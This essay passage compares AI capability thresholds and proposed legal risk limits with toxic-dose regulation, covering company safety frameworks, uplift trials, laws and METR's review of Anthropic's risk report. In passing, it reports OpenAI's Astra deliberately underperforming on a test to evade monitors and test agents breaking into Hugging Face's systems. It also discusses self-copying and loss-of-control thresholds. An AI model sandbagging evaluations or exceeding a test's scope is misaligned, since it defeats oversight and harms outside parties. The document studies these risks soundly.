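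NRC then fell behind schedule. In July it planned to issue the final rule on 31 December, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank. By 1 September, the group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the date as 17 February 2027. Two weeks later Nieh told Reuters that the wider overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). NRC had not issued a final radiation rule by the start of December.

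If NRC adopts the proposal unchanged, the rule will take effect 30 days after publication. States that license radioactive materials under agreements with NRC would then have to adopt an essentially identical graded approach, so they probably could not keep ALARA as a stricter requirement. Until the rule takes effect, NRC's licensees must still follow ALARA, although McDermott reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using it.

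## Is there a safe level of AI capability?

Some AI systems are almost certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows how capable a system must be to cause one. Leading AI companies have therefore chosen capability levels at which they add safeguards, much as the NRC chose 25 millirem as the dose at which licensees should start considering further reductions.

The companies call these levels capability thresholds. A capability threshold only marks where a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. A model below it may still carry some risk, unlike a dose below a toxicologist's threshold.

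OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model might cause such harm because someone uses it to make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, or without anyone intending it. Determining what level of capability is safe first requires a measure that can serve as the dose. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it helps a would-be attacker.

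### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most advanced models, use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

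Both figures identify models that deserve closer review, much as a one-in-a-million risk triggers further EPA review of air pollutants. Neither marks a known change in danger. The EU's figure is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the figure or change the figure as technology changes.

Compute affects risk mainly through the abilities it produces, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of another leading developer, illustrates this with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations about two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 10^27 today. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow more dangerous models over time, whereas the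 potency of a given dose of benzene does not change.

### Scores on dangerous-capability tests

Developers can also test a model's abilities directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that abilities are easier to evaluate than risk, which also depends on how many malicious people use a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

But nobody knows how much a higher score adds to the risk. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. A much stronger model could score no higher. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material during training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

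Tests are also simpler than real attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exercise in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The paper considers the exercise the best public evidence of its kind, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

### Help to a would-be attacker

The third candidate is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Of the candidates, it is the closest to what matters for misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly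 assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but they could have doubled the success rate or slightly lowered it. So few people finished that the trial, like a small animal study, cannot rule out an important effect.

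The models had beaten experts on written biology tests but gave little practical help in the trial. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Still, people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so it is poor evidence that current models are safe.

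Studies done entirely at a computer are cheaper but don't test laboratory skill, so a person who does well in one may still fail in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, recruited 57 novices for written questions and programming tasks.

Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the risk of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues propose calculating the harm from each type of attack as:

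expected harm a year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

AI could increase any of the three. They cite an estimate that cyberattacks already cause $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised this by 1%, it would add $1 billion to $10 billion of harm a year. But for biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

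### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that says which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In simplified form, the thresholds for the three most closely watched dangers are:

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
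|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | None | Could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale | Equals a skilled assistant for every researcher |
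| OpenAI, Critical | Enables experts to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | Attacks well-protected systems in new ways without human guidance | Outperforms human researchers, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with modest resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can automate any of its AI research teams |

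Anterola and colleagues call such thresholds ad hoc and say the companies have given little justification for them. A model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow.

Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to a toxicologist's. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum ability a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It treats a model below all of these levels as an acceptable risk because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This reasoning is sound if the company has foreseen the important routes to harm and its tests are accurate. But in April 2026 it added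 "tracked" levels below the critical ones, where it expects significant but less severe harm.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. The resulting buffer serves the same purpose as dividing a harmless animal dose by 100, but nobody has a well-tested way to choose its size. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

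Anthropic used to define a capability threshold as a sign of both a "meaningful increase in the level of risk" and a need for better safeguards, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In practice, the need to act seems to have mattered more than any known jump in risk. One early trigger was a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It then decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not require stronger safeguards. In 2025 it wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

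A developer can also change how it responds to a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic made this change because it was worried about competitors, not because it had evidence that the capabilities were less dangerous.

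### A model above the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level is the strongest candidate for a threshold that marks a real change in danger. OpenAI says that High abilities increase existing risks, while Critical ones could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Under the framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

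Astra was the first model to test this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger safeguards. The company had decided that these reduced the risk enough, and it limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

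Reaching the Critical level therefore delayed the release and changed its terms, but did not prevent it. Acting before the evidence was conclusive was sensible. EPA similarly uses a cautious default when it does not know how a chemical causes cancer. But these events do not show that Astra was safe just below the Critical level or unsafe just above it.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework before it released Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly date from 2023. There is also disagreement about where to set such thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that risk becomes intolerable well below the companies' highest levels.

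### Does the danger rise in steps?

An attack may have several stages, all of which must succeed. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of completing each stage to get the chance of completing them all. Suppose that an attack has five stages and that attackers have a 90% chance at each of the first four. The outcome then depends on the last:

| Chance of completing the last stage | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
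|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

As long as the last stage of an attack is impossible, help with the other stages adds no risk that the attack will succeed. The risk therefore has a true threshold, reached when the last stage becomes possible. Anthropic reasons similarly about new biological weapons, setting its threshold at the point where a model could replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier.

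But in the table, once the last stage becomes possible, the risk rises in proportion to the chance of completing it. It would jump only if AI took that stage from impossible to easy all at once. A stage can also be very difficult without being impossible. In the laboratory trial, five people completed the core tasks without AI, so for this group AI could only have changed a chance that was already above zero.

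Attackers also face different obstacles. One may lack technical knowledge and another money or patience, so a given improvement in AI removes the last obstacle for only some of them. The total risk across many attackers can rise smoothly even if the risk from each one rises sharply at a particular level of capability, just as a population may have no clear threshold for a poison when its members have different thresholds. Better software tools can also make an existing model more useful without new training.

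AI research is a better candidate for a real step, because each advance can help produce the next. If each gain in ability leads to another half as large, the gains shrink and add up to twice the first one. If each gain leads to another at least as large, they continue until something else, such as a shortage of computer chips, stops them. A small increase in a model's research ability could move progress from the first case to the second and greatly change what follows.

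Anthropic intends its threshold for automated research to mark the start of such a process, but admits it has been hard to put into practice. In July 2026 it revised the definition to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. So a real tipping point may exist even if no one can locate it in advance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) expects the same difficulty in forecasting when particular abilities could lead to a loss of human control over AI.

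Tests can also miss a threshold. Google DeepMind warns that other people may put more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than its own testers do. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. These failures mean that a model already past the threshold may appear safe in tests, but they don't show that danger rises gradually.

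### How far the comparison with dose holds

Cancer estimates start from tumours counted at high doses. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so researchers have to extrapolate upwards from laboratory trials, simulated attacks and smaller real harms to an event much worse than any of them. A straight line like EPA's would have no observed point to start from, so nobody could calculate its slope.

This also weakens the claim that every level of capability carries some risk. There are biological reasons to expect harm from small doses of carcinogens that damage DNA, but no similar reason to think that a chess program adds to the danger of a pandemic. It is more plausible that AI has a safe range of capability but that nobody knows where it ends.

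A larger dose of radiation makes leukaemia more likely but no more severe, whereas a more capable model could make an attack both more likely and more destructive. If the likelihood and size of an attack each rose in proportion to capability, doubling capability would quadruple the expected harm. OpenAI expects something similar in biology. It associates its High level with more frequent attacks using known agents, and its Critical level with new agents that could kill millions.

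Doses of a carcinogen generally add up, whereas one AI model can substitute for another. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, releasing a second may give attackers little new ability. Google DeepMind takes this into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every company relies on it, each can call its own contribution small while the total danger grows. Existing exposure to carcinogens, by contrast, is a reason to expect that even a small extra dose does harm.

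The relation between capability and harm also depends on how people use a model and protect themselves against it. Anterola and colleagues assign lower exposure to a model with restricted access than to one that anyone can use through its developer's service. They note that exposure can be higher still if the developer publishes the model itself, since users can then remove its safeguards. Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers to find and repair flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore expects capability thresholds to change as society adapts. The same level of capability could become unsafe as attackers learn, or safer as defences improve.

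Testing an AI system's capabilities can itself cause harm, whereas a laboratory can feed a carcinogen to rats without exposing its neighbours. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its research systems. Thresholds that apply only when a model is released would come too late to prevent an accident like this one.

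## Could the law set an acceptable risk of AI catastrophe?

A law could set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for releasing an AI model, but none of the main AI rules in Europe or the United States does. Some specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but the rules leave developers to decide what probability is acceptable. Nobody can yet estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe well enough to compare it with a limit.

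### Rules that leave the probability to developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk. The criteria must include measurable levels of model capability, but estimates of probability are optional. The European Commission supervises developers and could object to lax criteria, but the code sets no numerical limit on risk for it to enforce.

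The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027, require that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung quote this phrase in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The phrase is about as open to interpretation as "ample margin of safety" was in the Clean Air Act.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not set the probability at which a risk becomes material, so a developer can comply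 more easily by promising less.

In 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts would have had to judge what was reasonable, as they do in negligence cases. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

### Blocking a model in court

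The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and subject those evaluators to standards and licensing, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Those standards would probably help determine how much risk is acceptable. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill, whose text was not yet public.

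In June, Anthropic proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" (quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

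| Rule | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Figure for severity | Figure for probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Each developer, supervised by the Commission | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Each developer | Close to California's | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |

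Some critics object to the figures themselves. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the draft lets technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". The complaint has some merit. The draft does not call 50 deaths acceptable, but a model that threatened 40 people would fall below its limit, and the draft bars every other official from suspending a model.

The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Anthropic's draft puts it on the regulator, as the Supreme Court did in its Benzene ruling. But the Court let the regulator rely on cautious assumptions, whereas under the draft, as Hashim explains, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Benzene could hardly have met the draft's test of imminence either, because leukaemia usually appears years after exposure.

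The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who complains that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The vinyl chloride ruling kept cost out of the decision about what is safe, whereas the draft makes the harm of blocking a model part of the decision whether to act.

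It is reasonable to involve a court, because an administration could use the power to block models against companies it dislikes. That risk is a reason to have an independent judge, but not to tell the judge to weigh only one side's losses. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft left out some things the company wanted to see in law, and that the company would revise its wording on overriding state laws, which was "not precise enough".

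### Proposals for a numerical limit

Koessler and her co-authors made an early proposal for "risk thresholds", or limits on the probability and severity of harm. In their example, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X damage by more than Y percentage points. They did not give values for X or Y. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

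Most later proposals also call for numbers but leave others to choose them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that tolerable risk should eventually be expressed as a product of probability and severity, and that regulators should set it through a democratic process. It found no developer that had stated such a figure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and says that no major jurisdiction has set them yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" cannot be enforced consistently.

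Other industries do have figures. Koessler and colleagues list several:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation | A catastrophic failure should be no more likely than one in a billion per hour of flight |
| British nuclear plants | A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; below one in a million it is broadly acceptable |
| British transport of dangerous substances | For an accident killing 1,000 people, 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable; one in a million is acceptable |
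| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | For an accident killing 1,000 people, one in a billion a year is unacceptable; 1 in 100 billion is acceptable |

The two limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so lawmakers who wanted to copy another industry's limit would still have to choose which one. AI also has no obvious unit, like aviation's flight-hour, over which to measure risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but acknowledge that an attacker might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so the attack would fall outside that period.

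A regulator would also have to decide which risks to add together. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year, and each model carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Every release meets a limit of one in a million, but the combined risk is about 40 in a million a year. US space regulators faced a similar question about rocket launches. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

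Many developers consider only marginal risk, the risk their own model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they measure it against inconsistent baselines. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company's baseline includes the models it expects competitors to release, each could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

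Suppose that AI gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

These deaths could be independent of one another, as cancers from a pollutant roughly are. The total would then have a standard deviation of √8,000, or about 89, so it would almost certainly be between 7,600 and 8,400. Alternatively, AI could have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kill nobody.

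EPA's two measures for air pollutants are the same in both cases, with a maximum individual risk of one in a million and a population incidence of 8,000 a year. Neither measure accounts for how one person's death is related to another's.

A frequency-severity curve does contain it. Risk analysts call this an F-N curve, where F(N) is the chance in a year of an event or total that kills at least N people:

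| At least this many deaths | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain | One in a million |
| 7,000 | Almost certain | One in a million |
| 8,000 | About 1 in 2 | One in a million |
| 9,000 | Practically zero | One in a million |
| 1 million | Practically zero | One in a million |
| 8 billion | Practically zero | One in a million |

The first curve stays high until it drops abruptly near 8,000 deaths. The second is very low but extends to the whole population. The area under each curve, found by adding up F(N) for every value of N, is the expected number of deaths. It is about 8,000 for both curves, since the first gives 1 × 8,000 and the second gives one in a million × 8 billion.

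(In practice analysts usually plot single accidents on such a curve. Plotted that way, independent deaths would appear as thousands of events that each kill one person, and the contrast would be just as clear.)

Someone who counts only the expected loss of present lives should be indifferent between the two cases. Over a century, the independent risks would kill about 800,000 people, while the shared risk would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anyone. But after 8,000 deaths, survivors can find the cause, compensate families and tighten the rules. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, and it would prevent all future generations from existing. Legislators who treat the two cases as equal are taking a position on how much these differences matter, even if they never considered the question.

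### Drawing a limit on the curve

Regulators can draw a line on an F-N diagram and require the actual curve to stay below it. A common form is:

permitted F(N) = k ÷ N^α

The constant k sets the overall strictness, and α sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters.

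Extending such a line to extinction gives very small numbers. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is 8 million times 1,000, so with α equal to 1, the British figure of one in a million for 1,000 deaths becomes 1 in 8 trillion a year. The stricter Swiss figure becomes 1 in 800 quadrillion. If asteroids like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs 66 million years ago strike about once every 66 million years, the natural risk is more than 100,000 times the limit derived from the British figure.

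These results are a poor basis for a legal limit. Regulators drew the lines with lorries and tunnels in mind. Extending them to an event that kills everyone requires assuming a slope, much as estimating the cancer risk of a tiny dose from data on high doses does. Evidence about people's attitudes to accidents that kill 1,000 cannot show which slope is right for extinction.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses the same kind of curve to argue that as AI becomes more capable of causing harm, the acceptable probability of catastrophe falls towards zero, and so must developers' errors in aligning the AI. This holds only if the possible harm grows without limit. If the law counts only people alive now, the harm cannot exceed about 8 billion deaths, and the acceptable probability stays above zero. The curve still supports the weaker conclusion that a limit suitable for today's models could be much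 too lax for more dangerous ones.

### How far METR could check a claim of low risk

A numerical limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. The best recent test of whether anyone can is Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of it.

The argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, consists of a series of claims. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. Such words cover a wide range of probabilities. If the first means 1 in 20 and the second means 60%, the remaining risk could be as high as:

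1/20 × 40% = 2%

If they mean 1 in 1,000 and 80%, it is at most 1 in 5,000. These figures are illustrations, not Anthropic's estimates. The two results differ 100-fold, and even the lower one is 200 times one in a million.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so its finding of low risk gives only weak assurance.

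Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

METR had more access when it studied whether AI could dangerously accelerate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The additional access therefore helped METR, but the public still couldn't check its conclusion.

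Estimates of benzene's risk varied widely, but they started from the same group of workers, and anyone could repeat the calculations. There is no comparable procedure for AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. METR's conclusion that the risk is low is useful expert judgement, but it cannot establish whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a million.

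### Prohibition

In one respect, the argument for a ban is stronger for dangerous AI than it was for carcinogenic food colours. The government can withdraw a permitted dye that proves harmful, but it could not undo human extinction. When an error would be irreversible and nobody can put an upper limit on its probability, it makes sense to forbid the activity until someone can.

The main difficulty is deciding what to ban. A laboratory can test whether a dye causes cancer in animals, but a ban on AI would need a limit on capability or training compute, and nobody knows where the danger starts. A limit set too low could also prevent large benefits, including medical research that saves lives, whereas Congress gave up much less when it banned dyes.

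Developers often add that a ban in one country would let less careful rivals take the lead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this arms-race logic has led governments to accept lower safety standards. Reckless rivals are a reason to seek an international agreement, but their recklessness does not make a company's own model safer.

### Feasible controls

Like EPA's 1976 rule for vinyl chloride, an AI law could require the best available controls, such as strong security, independent testing and monitoring of models inside the company. The great advantage of this approach is that inspectors could check whether a developer had these controls without anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The requirements could also become stricter as methods improved.

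Such a law would set no limit on the remaining risk. If the best available safeguards left a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer that had installed them could still release its model. METR's review makes this a practical concern, since if the risk has been low mainly because models were not very capable, the available safeguards may not keep it low as capabilities increase.

### A fixed number

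Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance would prevent companies from deciding, after they have built a model, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. It would also let regulators demand the same level of protection from biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. And regulators would decide how much risk is acceptable instead of companies, which Koessler and colleagues favor because they consider regulators the most legitimate people to make that decision.

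The strongest objection is that a numerical limit would be falsely precise. A limit of one in a million means little if a developer's risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. The limit could also do harm, because a company whose product depends on meeting it has a strong incentive to choose favourable assumptions, and the resulting figure would look more scientific than the guesses behind it. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single expert controls the result. That would make manipulation harder, though all the experts could still be wrong.

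Supporters of numerical limits argue that people who refuse to state an acceptable risk still accept one. A company that releases a model with some chance of causing a catastrophe has accepted that chance, and so has a government that could have stopped it. The supporters are right, and EPA's unexplained choices under the Clean Air Act show how an agency can leave the public unaware of such a decision. But their argument is about how much risk to tolerate, and it doesn't answer the objection that nobody can measure the risk. A legislature could reasonably declare a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction intolerable even though nobody can calculate the actual chance.

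To enforce the limit, AI regulators would also need default assumptions, as regulators of carcinogens have, for example about how many attackers would try to misuse a model and how many would get past its safeguards. Until those exist, it is safer to use the limit to prompt further investigation than as the sole test for releasing a model.

### A two-step test

An AI law could follow the vinyl chloride ruling by first prohibiting any intolerable risk of catastrophe, regardless of commercial loss, and then requiring developers to reduce smaller risks as far as is reasonable. British safety regulators already use two limits in a similar way. They treat risks above the upper limit as unacceptable and require risks between the two limits to be as low as reasonably practicable.

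This approach prevents profit or competition from justifying an intolerable risk, and it still calls for improvements below the limit. It is the best of the four in principle, but its first step depends on the probability that METR could not establish. Excluding all benefits from that step might also be a mistake for AI, since a model that slightly raises the risk of one catastrophe could reduce the risk of another, for example by speeding up vaccine development. A law could count deaths prevented as well as deaths caused, while still excluding revenue.

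Whoever drafts the first step also has to decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe a year, and experts can say only that the risk is low. If the developer has to prove that its model meets the limit, it will fail, and it cannot release the model. If the government instead has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, it will fail too, and the release will go ahead. With evidence as weak as it was in late 2026, the choice of who has the burden of proof would affect the outcome more than whether the limit was one in a million or one in 10,000.
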